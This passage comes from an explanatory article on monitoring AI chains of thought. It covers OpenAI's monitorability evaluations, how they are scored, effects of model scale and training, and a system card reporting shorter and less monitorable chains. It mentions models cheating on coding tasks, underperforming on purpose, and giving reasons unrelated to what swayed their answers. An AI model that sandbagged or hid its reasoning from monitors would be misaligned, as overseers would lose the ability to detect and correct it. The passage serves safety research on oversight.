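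A university might want to use the model as a tutor. The evidence from the second study would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested. The university could treat the answers as based on the written reasoning only conditionally, because nobody has tested that link. It should not present the chain to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Under the scheme, our audit licenses the claim that the tested step shaped 30 answers. The claim that those 30 chains also describe the model's reasoning correctly is only conditionally licensed, because the auditor did not test it.

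The scheme counts an inconclusive test as a lack of support, so researchers who test a link and get an unclear result end up with "not licensed", while those who never test it get "conditionally licensed". The scheme would be better if it distinguished inconclusive tests from evidence against a link.

### Measuring monitorability directly

OpenAI has largely set faithfulness aside and instead measures how well a monitor can predict particular facts about a model's behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reason with long multiplication. A model may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves its chain of thought incomplete, but a monitor that also has this fact can still follow the work.

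OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solution methods and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

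In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

In nearly every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and outputs. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitorability changed little over two large reinforcement learning runs, apart from an increase near the start.

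Larger models seemed harder to monitor in a series that OpenAI trained with pretraining compute varying by a factor of about 100. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its chain of thought was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra reasoning the smaller model needs a "monitorability tax". The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

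Training a model to reason briefly does not always make its chain of thought less faithful or monitorable, despite the relation between length and monitorability. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found this by comparing three such training methods on three reasoning models.

#### A decline that was noise

In these evaluations, as in other hint experiments, chance differences can look like real effects. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the added hint or other change and 30 times without it, and takes the difference in how often the behaviour occurs. Originally, it kept every question with a positive difference. But when a change has no real effect, the difference will still be positive about half the time, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that wasn't there.

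Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether there is an effect and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. In an evaluation of whether monitors can detect deliberate underperformance, this resolved an apparent decline in the score late in one training run. After about step 600, the model rarely underperformed on purpose, and too few valid questions remained to calculate a score. A falling score can therefore mean that the behaviour has become rare, even if the chains are as informative as before.

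#### GPT-6 Astra

The decline in monitorability reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appears to be real. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's chains of thought were harder to monitor than Sol's own at most lengths, though Sol might be better at interpreting its own chains, which would exaggerate the gap. OpenAI found that most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. It attributes the shorter chains to a reduced tendency and need to write out reasoning. In several evaluations, the gap mostly closed when the chains were longer.

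In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer chains of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion. Yet Astra mentioned the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in hint experiments, where models tend to mention a hint in their thinking and leave it out of the answer. Investigators should check both the chain of thought and the final answer when they have access to both.

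Some of the other differences had nothing to do with the chains. In an evaluation of whether models ask for confirmation before acting, for example, most of the errors OpenAI reviewed were disagreements between the monitor and the program that supplied the correct labels.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. They found that base models that predict text better can also reason more without a chain, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain. Pachocki and colleagues describe the ability to reason without a chain and the ability to control the chain as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can answer directly may still write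 out its reasoning, as most of the models in Dhoot and Hao's experiments did.
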